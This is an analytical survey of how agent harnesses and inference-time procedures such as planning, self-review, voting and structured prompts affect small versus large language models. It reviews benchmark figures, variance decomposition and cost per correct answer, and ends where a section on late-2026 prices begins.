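| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
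|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% / 51% | 23% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% / 74% | 60% / 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% / 84% | 66% / 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The result contradicted the prediction. With planner-actor-rater, Opus, the most capable Claude model in the test, gained 14 points, and Haiku, the smallest in Anthropic's range, gained 11. Excluding the faulty attempts, they gained 28 and 19. The gap between the two models was 24 points under ReAct and grew to 27 under planner-actor-rater, or 33 without the faulty attempts. Planner-then-executor made Haiku worse and widened the gap to 43 points, or 58 without the faulty attempts.

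Starace also tested the interaction with a regression on both difficulty levels. The regression compares odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). Each interaction term is the logarithm of how much a harness multiplied Haiku's odds relative to how much it multiplied Opus's. A term of zero means the harness multiplied both models' odds by the same factor.

| Harness, compared with ReAct | Haiku's term, all attempts | Haiku's term, faulty attempts left out |
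|---|---|---|
| Planner-actor-rater | −0.015 | −0.531 |
| Planner-then-executor | −0.972 | −2.129 |

Planner-actor-rater helped Haiku about as much as Opus when all attempts are counted. With the faulty attempts excluded, it helped Haiku somewhat less, though the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Planner-then-executor clearly helped Haiku less than Opus in both analyses. With the faulty attempts excluded, its odds ratio for Haiku was only 0.12 times its odds ratio for Opus.

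Counting the faulty attempts as failures understates how much the harnesses helped the Claude models, but leaving them out may overstate it. The fault occurred after the software had trimmed old material from the context, which happens in long runs, and long runs probably come from harder questions. The true figures are likely somewhere in between.

On the 53 easier questions, Haiku was more sensitive to the choice of harness than Opus but gained nothing from the more elaborate ones. Haiku's best and worst harnesses were 23 points apart, while Opus's were 13 points apart, or 3 without the faulty attempts. But Haiku scored 46% with both ReAct and planner-actor-rater, and 23% with planner-then-executor. Its wider spread comes entirely from a harness that hurt it, so it doesn't support the prediction.

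It is unclear why planning first hurt Haiku, possibly because the second copy is told to follow the plan and nothing in the harness sends a bad plan back for revision. ReAct also had different tools from the two planning harnesses, including a web browser instead of a search tool. Comparing the two planning harnesses with each other avoids this problem. On the harder questions, replacing planner-actor-rater with planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 20 or 26 points and Opus's by 4 or 1.

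Zhang and colleagues found a hint of the same effect on τ-bench's retail tasks. They ran Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 under the benchmark's four built-in harnesses. Sonnet led by 0.067 under three of them and by 0.200 under the fourth, which adds worked examples to the prompt. But there were only 15 tasks, each run once, so those leads amount to one task and three tasks. Rerunning one of Sonnet's set-ups changed its score by two tasks. Earlier researchers had also found that some of the benchmark's worked examples overlap with its test questions, though in the airline section.

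Small open models can perform poorly with general-purpose harnesses too. When Ye and colleagues ran the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, its average score over the three benchmarks fell from 23% to 16%. Its AppWorld score fell from 27% to 11%. They blame the large set of tools and the long prompts. However, they did not run a stronger model under Claude Code on these benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger model's scores would have fallen less.

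A model's ability to follow a procedure also depends on more than its size. mini-SWE-agent requires every reply to contain a command in a particular format. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, repeated format errors ended 15 of 18 runs with the smallest Qwen model and 16 of 18 with the largest. They ended no runs with Granite, which is smaller than the largest Qwen model.

### Weak models reviewing their own work

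Many harnesses have a model check its own work, which works only if the model can recognise its mistakes. The self-review columns of the chemistry table give results for runs in which a second copy of the model reads every proposed step before it is carried out, then accepts or replaces it. In the version with guidance, the second copy also has notes that Ye and colleagues adapted from the tuned harness.

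The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, the weakest model tested this way, replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed. Reviewing without guidance lowered its success rate from 16% to 12%. Reviewing with guidance raised it to 36%, but the same model reached 48% when the harness applied the knowledge through code. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model's edits did more harm than good. That is a fair conclusion from the comparison with the coded harness, but guided review more than doubled the original 16%, and the drop without guidance was only four tasks out of 100.

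For the strongest models, guided review worked slightly better than the coded harness, by 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unguided review did little even for these models, raising their average across six combinations of model and benchmark from 68.6% to 69.2%. Most of the benefit of guided review therefore came from the notes, which weak models were worse at applying.

Replacing many steps is not harmful in itself. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the 9-billion-parameter model's chemistry steps to produce training examples, it replaced 88.4% of those steps, and 59.4% of the tasks succeeded. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 94% of the text in those runs, so the small model contributed very little.

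Haiku improved with planner-actor-rater, which suggests that a weaker model can sometimes benefit from checking its own work. The rater in that harness only accepts a finished answer or sends it back with a reason. Because it can't replace a good step with a bad one, it may be safer for a model with poor judgement. Starace did not test the rater separately, so the gain could also have come from the planner, which revises its plan after each rejection.

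### Stronger models that no longer need the help

A capable model may do by itself what a harness would otherwise make it do. *Beyond the Model* compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a fuller coding product, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On 300 tasks that involve fixing bugs in real software, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In public leaderboard results, the lead of OpenHands, another full harness, over mini-SWE-agent also fell, from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

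The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest in the study's ranking, only a little. It helped V3 and V3.1 more, but made almost no difference to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. R1 took only 9 steps per task under OpenCode, compared with 36 for V3, so it hardly used what the harness offered. However, R1 and V3 are the same size, and none of the ten models is small, so these results are evidence about capability and only indirectly about size.

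METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete, found no clear benefit from specialised harnesses with two strong models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 under Claude Code and GPT-5 under OpenAI's Codex, and compared each with the same model under METR's own general harness. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for luck, Claude Code beat the general harness in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as much text to work with under Claude Code barely changed the result.

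However, METR's general harness for GPT-5 was not minimal. It generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model rate them. The test therefore shows that strong models gained little from switching to a specialised harness, but it does not show how they would do with hardly any harness. In earlier trials, METR also saw no major improvement from Claude Code with two weaker models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. None of these models is among its maker's smaller ones, so we can infer little from the results about how small models would do.

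*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a theoretical result by Gai and colleagues (2026) that predicts a decline of this kind. A harness that calls a model repeatedly can work out things that no single call can. To take an invented example, a model that can name a person's parents in one call could list all their ancestors if the harness called it again for each new name. The harness loses this advantage if the model is larger, the task is easier or the model reasons for longer, because one call can then complete the task. The prediction applies only to tasks that the larger model can handle in one call.

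More open-ended work doesn't show the decline. *Beyond the Model* also tested the ten models on 70 tasks that involve writing a whole program from scratch and 54 that involve finding a way to use an existing code collection. On these, OpenCode mainly helped the stronger models. On the full set of 200 program-writing tasks, it raised the scores of the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models by 8.8 and 7.3 points. A program can run to tens of thousands of lines, so even the best models need help organising the work. This fits Gai and colleagues' account, but it means the largest gains on hard tasks can go to the strongest models.

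### Does the benefit rise and then fall?

The benefit of a procedure may rise with capability and then fall, which would reconcile these results. A very weak model can't follow the procedure, a middling one can use it, and a strong one does well without it. The DeepSeek results on software repair fit this pattern, as do those on the harder GAIA questions. With the faulty attempts left out, and with the models listed in order of their ReAct scores, planner-actor-rater added 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet, 28 for Opus, 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. But the first three models come from one company and the last two from others, and Starace attributes the difference to model family, not capability.

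The rise and fall in gains could also come simply from measuring them in percentage points. Suppose a procedure triples every model's odds of success. A model at 5% rises to 14%, one at 50% to 75%, and one at 95% to 98%. The gains are 9, 25 and 3 points, so the middle model seems to benefit most even though the effect on the odds was the same for all three. A rise and fall in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that mid-strength models make better use of a procedure.

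Starace's regression uses odds, which avoids this problem. It gives stronger evidence that some models are too weak for a procedure than that others are too strong to benefit much from it. Haiku did much worse than Opus with planner-then-executor however he treated the faulty attempts, and its accuracy also fell, which is a loss on any scale. GPT-5.5 benefited significantly less than Opus from both elaborate harnesses when he left out the faulty attempts, but not when he counted them.

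The early rise also seems to depend on how much of the work is left to the model. Mingbird's rule against repetition requires no skill from the model, and it helped one with 0.75 billion parameters. The tuned chemistry harness, which does part of the reasoning in code, multiplied the odds of success by 4.5 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, 4.8 for the 35-billion one, 2.8 for both DeepSeek models and 1.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benefit therefore mostly declines from the weakest model upward, with little early rise.

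When the model has to carry out the procedure itself, weak models often gain little or get worse. Planning hurt Haiku, and guided self-review helped the 35-billion-parameter Qwen less than code did. The written guides that Alkiek and colleagues tested had inconsistent effects on models below 3 billion parameters, and the weakest model in *SkillsBench* gained the least from the skills it was given. Voting is a partial exception because software does all the counting, but extra votes still can't help a model whose most common answer is wrong.

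The main weakness of the rise-and-fall account is that it can fit almost any result. If weak models gain most, a defender can say that the models tested are past the peak, and if strong models gain most, as they did when writing whole programs, that the task is so hard that even they have not reached it. To test the account, researchers would have to predict where the peak lies for a given task and procedure before running the experiment, then test enough models to see both sides of it. Starace made his prediction in advance, but he predicted only a decline, and his five models came from three companies.

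## What variance across models shows

Another way to compare size with procedure is to ask which accounts for more of the variation in scores. The variation alone doesn't show that procedures can't close the gap, even if most of it lies between models. It also doesn't show that the choice of model matters less, even if different models score more alike under some procedure.

### Splitting four scores into parts

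Suppose a small and a large model take the same test under two procedures, A and B:

| | Procedure A | Procedure B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Large model | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Average | 55 | 67.5 | 61.25 |
| Gap | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |

The large model averages 11.25 points above the overall average of 61.25, and the small model averages 11.25 below it. Procedure B averages 6.25 points above the overall average, and A averages 6.25 below it. If these two effects simply added up, the small model under A would score 61.25 − 11.25 − 6.25 = 43.75. It scores 40, which is 3.75 points lower. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 3.75 points, and this difference is the interaction.

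Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so each effect's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of all three squares. The squares are 126.6 for the model, 39.1 for the procedure and 14.1 for the interaction, which gives shares of about 70%, 22% and 8%.

Procedure B halves the gap between the small and large models, even though model size accounts for 70% of the variance and the interaction between model and procedure for only 8%. The gap depends on the model effect and the interaction, while the procedure's own effect cancels out because it moves both models equally. The gap is 2 × (11.25 + 3.75) = 30 points under A and 2 × (11.25 − 3.75) = 15 under B. Halving it requires an interaction only a third as large as the model effect. Because variance shares are proportional to squared effects, the interaction's share is then only a ninth of the model's.

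Conversely, procedure can account for most of the variance in scores without narrowing the gap between the models. If the small model scores 40 with one procedure and 60 with another, and the large model scores 50 and 70, procedure accounts for 80% of the variance and the model for 20%, but the gap is 10 points under both procedures.

The shares also depend on which models a researcher tests. If the large model in the table scored 90 and 95 instead of 70 and 75, the model's share would rise to 89%, though B would still narrow the gap by 15 points.

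### How far a result generalises

Real experiments also vary the tasks, the wording of the prompts and the number of runs. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurements, extends the same arithmetic to all of these. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with language models, describes the aim as finding out how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under others the researcher considers equally acceptable.

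The researcher first decides what to compare, such as models, and treats everything else that affects the scores as a condition of measurement. They then estimate how much variance comes from each condition and each combination of conditions. How much of this variance counts as error depends on how the scores will be used. A harness that lowers every model's score by 10 points makes the scores misleading as absolute measures but doesn't change the ranking. If the harness interacts with the model, lowering some scores more than others, it can change the ranking too.

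More data reduces only some measurement error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that differences due to test items, wordings and repeated runs shrink as researchers average over more of them. Differences due to a fixed choice, such as the model or the scoring method, shrink only if researchers test several alternatives. Running one model under one harness a hundred times gives a precise score for that combination, but doesn't show how the model would do under another harness.

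### Ranking agents and ranking models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The data cover 29,923 attempts at tasks by 54 models under 13 harnesses. Their formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models is

R = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)).

M is the variance between models' underlying abilities. T measures how much models' relative performance changes from task to task, and H measures how much it changes from harness to harness. E is the remaining variance, including luck. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are t and h. An R of 1 means the ranking would hold exactly under new tasks and harnesses of the same sort.

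In a hypothetical case where M is 1, T is 2, H is 0.5 and E is 3.3, R is 0.76 with 50 tasks and two harnesses. Unlimited tasks would raise R only to 0.80, because H/h would stay at 0.25. Using five harnesses with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.87.

Hardy and colleagues found the same limit in the real data. Unlimited extra tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

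Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking particular pairs of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models alone. The ranges differ because the harness's contribution counts as part of the score when ranking pairs and as error when ranking models. The first range is relevant to a company that will deploy one model in one harness, and the second to someone who wants to know whether the model is better.

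Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models would match on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. With a match as weak as the one on Online-Mind2Web, switching harnesses could change which model looks best.

In an analysis of all nine benchmarks together, the odds that results varied more across models than across harnesses were about even. Model and harness might matter about equally, or there might be too little data to tell.

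The data are sparse. No benchmark had more than three harnesses, and on some benchmarks hardly any models ran under more than one. Only one of 13 models ran under both harnesses on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, and only two of 24 did on the software repair benchmark. With so few harnesses, any estimate of how much a harness's effect varies between models is imprecise and depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. Even on Online-Mind2Web, where 10 of the 13 models ran under both harnesses, the 95% interval for the agreement figure of 0.151 runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Repeated runs of the same combination on the same task were also rare, so the analysis could not separate chance from three-way interactions between task, model and harness.

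The study is limited in what it can show about size because it counts one model at two reasoning settings as two models. GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort, for example, have the same weights and differ only in inference procedure. Some of the variance that the study attributes to models therefore comes from inference procedure.

The models are also mostly frontier models of fairly similar ability, and reliability rises as the models being ranked differ more in ability. In the invented case above, raising M from 1 to 4 lifts R from 0.76 to 0.93 with no change to the tasks or harnesses. A leaderboard that ran from 1-billion-parameter models to the largest ones would probably rank them much more reliably, so the low figures are not evidence that size hardly matters.

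### When a small share hides a large effect

Shares of variance differ greatly depending on whether researchers analyze single pass-or-fail outcomes or average scores. Suppose one model passes 50% of tasks and another passes 70%. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the combined outcomes have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each model's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.6, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The 20-point gap therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variance in outcomes.

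*What Does a Harness Buy?* cites Vasundra Srinivasan's finding that the choice of agent explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the combination of agent and task explained 7% to 23%. Agents' success rates can differ a good deal even when the choice of agent explains under 3% of the variance.

Prompts accounted for little of the variance in error in a study of chat models that worked without harnesses. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several styles of prompt. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students went on to learn, and broke down the squared errors by source. The choice of model accounted for 7% of the variance in error, the choice of prompt for 2%, and the interaction between the two for another 2%.

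Most of the variance came from interactions between the lesson and other factors. The interaction of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14%, and the interaction of model, aspect of teaching and transcript for 19%. Changing the prompt could therefore change a particular lesson's rating considerably, but no prompt was reliably better across lessons. Sadrieh similarly found that a wording that suits one question often fails on another.

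The 2% is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0% to 58%. All the models were poor at this task. Their ratings agreed with each other more than with expert observers' ratings, and were often negatively related to what students learned. When every model makes much the same mistakes, the choice of model can't account for much of the error, even if the models differ widely on other tasks.

### Structured prompts and a scale that stops at 5

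Some researchers take a smaller spread in results as a sign that a procedure has made them more dependable. Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, tested prompts that spell out a request under fixed headings. Peng's own scheme has eight headings, including purpose, audience, method and tone, and an existing scheme, CO-STAR, has six. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote travel guides, business analyses and technical explanations for 60 tasks in Chinese, English and Japanese. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V3, gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 5 for how well it matched what the user probably wanted.

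The paper's best-known figure is a 24-fold fall in standard deviation, from 0.470 with plain one-sentence prompts to 0.020 with CO-STAR. Peng presents this as a fall in the differences between languages, so it should not be read as a measure of how far models converge. But the two numbers match the standard deviation of all nine averages, one for each model in each language, which mixes differences between languages with differences between models.

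The spread between models also fell sharply. In Japanese, for example, it dropped from 0.732 to 0.025. But under CO-STAR almost all the averages were at the top of the scale, so the test couldn't show much difference between the models. In English, Claude lost no marks over the 60 tasks, GPT-4o lost one and Gemini lost three.

Much of the 24-fold fall in standard deviation follows from the maximum score of 5. Under CO-STAR, the nine averages fell short of 5 by a total of 0.2. Even if one average had accounted for the whole shortfall, which would give the largest possible spread, the standard deviation would have been only 0.067. Any prompt that raised the overall average this high would therefore have cut the standard deviation at least sevenfold.

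Peng also reports that the weakest model gained most, and calls this weak-model compensation. The comparison is between plain prompts and prompts that another large model, Qwen-Max, had expanded under the eight headings:

| Model | Plain prompt | Expanded prompt | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.956 | 4.961 | 1.006 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 4.656 | 4.833 | 0.178 | 52% |
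| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.778 | 4.994 | 0.217 | 98% |

Gemini gained 4.6 times as much as Claude from expanded prompts, but it had 4.7 times as much room to improve. Over its 180 answers, Gemini lost 188 marks with plain prompts and 7 with expanded ones, while Claude lost 40 and then 1. Both models recovered nearly all the marks they had lost, so the scale can't show whether the expanded prompts helped Gemini more.

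Peng, who created the eight-heading scheme and runs the platform that expanded the prompts, acknowledges the ceiling as a rival explanation but prefers compensation. One reason is that Gemini ended up almost level with Claude, but a ceiling would have the same result. Peng also argues that the pattern holds in all three languages, but in English GPT-4o gained slightly more than Gemini (0.533 against 0.517). Deciding between the explanations would require a harder test or a finer scale, and Peng also recommends a finer scale.

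None of this is direct evidence about small models, since all three models are large. Gemini 2.5 Pro is considered the weak one only because it scored about 3.7 with plain prompts in Chinese and Japanese. In English it scored 4.45, slightly above GPT-4o.

### Models that agree because they all do badly

Scores near 0% are forced close together, just as scores near 100% are. If two models average 98% on a test, their scores can differ by at most 4 points, and the same is true if they average 2%. Two models can therefore look interchangeable either because both get almost every question right or because both get almost every question wrong.

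Peng's earlier paper has an example. Peng (2026), in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, ran a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-max and Kimi. The table shows average quality scores for the English tasks, and the standard deviation between the three models on the same task, averaged over tasks:

| English prompt | Average score, out of 5 | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|
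| Plain sentence | 4.13 | 0.78 |
| Headings as raw JSON | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| Headings written by hand | 2.90 | 0.81 |
| Headings expanded by AI | 3.48 | 0.59 |

The models differed least under the raw JSON prompt, which also produced by far the worst answers, so choosing a prompt for its low spread across models would have meant choosing the worst one.

In Chinese and Japanese, the plain prompts had the lowest spread. In Chinese it was 0.160, compared with 0.452 for the handwritten headings and 0.571 for the expanded ones. Peng calls this an artifact. One of the five marks in the quality score was for obeying explicit constraints, and a plain prompt contains none to break, so all three models scored close to the maximum and therefore close to each other.

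That argument is sound, but it applies equally to the later paper, where it was the structured prompts that scored near the maximum. The earlier paper also measured how well answers matched the user's intentions, which is the measure the later paper relies on. On that measure, structured prompts reduced the spread between models in Chinese but increased it in Japanese, from 0.459 to more than 0.72. In English, handwritten headings barely changed the spread and expanded ones increased it. The earlier experiment also used random sampling for the plain prompts but not for the structured ones. That should have widened the spread of the plain prompts, so it can't explain why their spread was low.

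In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how much the scores of one model, Qwen-plus, varied when instructions were rewritten. They took 12,000 instructions, had another model rewrite each in ten ways, and scored the answers to all 132,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less spread between versions, and one measure accounted for 70% of the variation in the other. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law.

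Part of the relationship between average score and spread follows from the scale. Suppose ten versions of an instruction score 95 and the eleventh scores 20. The single failure lowers the average to 88 and raises the standard deviation to about 22, so the two change together without any deeper cause. Xie and colleagues also found a group of instructions with below-average scores and little spread, which they label "Consistent Mediocrity". Low spread is a useful sign of reliability only when the score is high and the test is hard enough for the models to differ.

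### Model choice against harness choice on software repair

Scores on real software repairs are further from both the minimum and the maximum. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 350 such tasks in eight programming languages. Every agent got the same request and starting files, and had one hour per task. One experiment ran nine models under OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, and another ran two models under five harnesses.

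Scores under OpenClaw ranged from 48.6% for Seed 2.0-mini to 78.0% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 29.4 points. With Qwen 3.6-flash as the model, the best and worst harnesses were 27.4 points apart. The choice of harness appears almost as important as the choice of model, judging by these two figures.

Ranges are a poor basis for that comparison because each depends on its two most extreme results. Without Seed 2.0-mini, the range across models falls from 29.4 points to 16.6. With GLM 5.1 instead of Qwen, the range across harnesses is 12.5 points. A range also tends to widen with the number of items tested, and the researchers tested nine models but only five harnesses.

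The experiment with two models is more useful, because it is crossed:

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% | 7.4 |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% | 8.5 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% | 12.0 |
| nanobot | 60.9% | 47.4% | 13.5 |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% | 24.5 |

If we split the variance in these ten scores as we did for the four in the invented example, the harness accounts for about 51%, the model for 41% and the interaction between them for 9%. The interaction reflects how the gap between the models changes with the harness, such as from 24.5 points under GenericAgent to 7.4 under OpenClaw.

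This is good evidence that a better harness can help a weaker model more. The ceiling doesn't explain all of the change in the gap, since Qwen failed 1.7 times as often as GLM under GenericAgent and 1.3 times as often under OpenClaw. Each task had only one run, but the gap changed by 17 points, more than three times the standard error of about 5 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation even though these are the widest and narrowest of five gaps. The main weakness is the sample of only two models. Zheng and colleagues describe Qwen 3.6-flash as a small, low-cost model, but they compare it with GLM by tier and price, not by parameter count.

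A harness effect can also come from how researchers connect the harness to the test. Zheng and colleagues first tried OpenClaw with a minimal connection that required the model to write its changes as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied to the code. When the model edited the files directly and ordinary software produced the patch, it solved 73.4%. The model and harness were the same both times, and the 54-point improvement is larger than any difference between models or harnesses in the study.

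An error in the test can also change the differences between models. Some of the original task files contained later versions of the code, including the fixes. When Zheng and colleagues removed these later versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points on the affected tasks, while GPT-5.5's score hardly changed.

### Changing the harness and running it again

Two runs of the same model in the same harness rarely give identical results, so some of the difference between any two harnesses is random variation between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten reruns of the same set-up on software repair tasks differed by up to 6 points. Switching off random sampling did not remove the variation.

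*What Does a Harness Buy?* compares the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same set-up. It tests seven models under Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of a software repair benchmark, and four of them on 445 of the remaining tasks. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical pair of runs. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

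These changes mostly cancel out, because some tasks go from failure to success and others from success to failure. Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses were within 1.5 points of each other on the hard tasks. On the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, and the data rule out an average difference of more than 2 points. For individual models, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were 5 points or less.

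A single run can give a misleading estimate of the difference between harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

The researchers also checked whether each harness had tasks it reliably won. With the two Qwen models, they looked at tasks on which two harnesses had different outcomes in both runs. The same harness won both times on five tasks, and the winner changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models under the same harness, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 such tasks. This fits poorly with the results of Hardy and colleagues, who estimated an 84% probability that harnesses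 affect which tasks get solved more than models do. But the leaderboard they studied includes harnesses built for a single benchmark, which may differ more than three general coding products do.

### Why the two harness studies disagree

Splitting the variance in both studies in the same way makes the disagreement look even larger. The figures for *What Does a Harness Buy?* use the hard tasks and average any repeated runs:

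| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction and rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench*, 2 models and 5 harnesses | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?*, 7 models and 3 harnesses | 96% | Under 1% | 4% |

Most of the contrast between the two studies comes from which models and harnesses the researchers tested. The seven models in one study range from solving about a quarter of the hard tasks to solving more than four fifths, while the two in *Claw-SWE-Bench* are much closer together. *Claw-SWE-Bench* has more varied harnesses. Its best three are within about 3 points of each other with GLM 5.1 and 8 with Qwen 3.6-flash, and the large differences come from nanobot and GenericAgent. The studies agree fairly well that good harnesses give similar results with a capable model, and they disagree mainly because *Claw-SWE-Bench* also includes poor harnesses.

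Other studies also give mixed results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites one in which scores span 23.8 points across six harnesses tested on the same set of models. In another, scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness. No single figure for how much harnesses matter can apply to every choice of models, harnesses and tasks.

Even when harnesses make no difference on average, they can change the gap between two models. On the larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 by about 5 points under Claude Code, 2.5 under mini-SWE-agent and 13.5 under OpenCode. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 of Qwen3.8's attempts, 33 of which failed. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which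 is suggestive but not statistically significant.

OpenCode did not hold every model back. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with it than with mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, though the difference was under 2 points on the larger set. A developer therefore can't assume that a harness that suits one model will suit a smaller one, and has to test each model and harness together, with repeated runs. Forty-five tasks are too few, because a test of that size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

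The smallest models in *What Does a Harness Buy?* have 27 and 35 billion parameters, so its narrow limits on harness effects may not hold for models that fit on a phone. For the smallest model in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, switching from pi to Mingbird changed the score about twice as much as rerunning the model under Mingbird.

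## What the procedures cost and whether the comparisons are fair

A claim that a small model matches a large one usually rests on two scores, and it is only as good as the conditions behind them. Five questions catch most of the problems, and each affects a result described earlier:

| Question | A result it affects |
|---|---|
| Is the total cost matched? | The computation table for the 1-billion- and 405-billion-parameter Llamas leaves out the scorers |
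| Did a larger model help? | GPT-5 wrote the guides that Alkiek and colleagues gave to small models |
| Did both models get the procedure? | With those guides, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat a GPT-4o that had none |
| Is the large model current? | DisCIPL came close to o1, a model from 2024 |
| Is the difference larger than chance? | The 8-billion-parameter agent with three roles beat a 33-billion-parameter model by three tasks out of 168 |

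A result can fail one of these checks and still be useful. GPT-5 wrote each guide once, so if a developer uses the same guides to answer a million questions, GPT-5's help costs almost nothing per question. DisCIPL's planner writes a new program for every request, and a scorer has to process every answer, so those costs grow with use.

### Gains that did not carry over

Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, surveyed earlier tests of such procedures and found that the tests used many different benchmarks and models, which makes the reported gains hard to compare. They then tested six procedures across a range of models and benchmarks: step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, ReAct, Tree of Thoughts (a search through branching lines of reasoning), Graph of Thoughts (which can also merge the branches) and debate between several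 models.

According to the *TMLR* paper's own summary, each procedure hurt performance on at least one benchmark. All six helped on average only on GSM8K and a document-merging task. On every other benchmark, at least one procedure made at least one model worse.

Jerge and Evans also found that procedures which greatly helped weaker models often did nothing for better ones. This supports the idea that procedures narrow the gap, but small models have improved quickly, and one from 2026 may resemble the study's better models more than its weaker ones. A procedure that helped a weak model in 2023 may therefore not help a small model today.

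*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* reports similar problems with simpler methods, such as asking a model to reread the question. Its replication experiments used seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### The cost of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines price and accuracy by dividing the expected cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs 1 cent and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 4 cents on average.

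If a human expert takes over any problem they can solve more cheaply than the model, two-digit addition costs $0.000048 per problem with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and $0.019 with o1, about 400 times as much. On the 2024 AIME problems, Llama is the more expensive option, at $15.33 per problem compared with $2.85 for o1, because the expert does much more of the work when the model is Llama.

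Voting does poorly on this measure. Voting over 15 answers costs 15 times as much as generating one, so it would have to raise accuracy 15-fold to break even. If it raises accuracy from 60% to 79%, each correct answer costs about 11 times as much as before. Erol and colleagues found that voting and self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, were rarely worth their cost with models from 2024 and early 2025.

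But the measure counts only the price of another attempt as the cost of a wrong answer. That is reasonable if someone will notice the error, but paying 11 times as much for half as many errors can be sensible when errors would go unnoticed and do damage.

*Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) compared o1-mini with o1, whose reasoning tokens cost five times as much. After four rounds of error correction, o1-mini cost as much per solved task as o1, although their success rates differed by 33 points. When a person wrote a general strategy into the prompt, solving all 50 tasks with o1-mini cost less than solving four with o1.

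### A worked example at late-2026 prices

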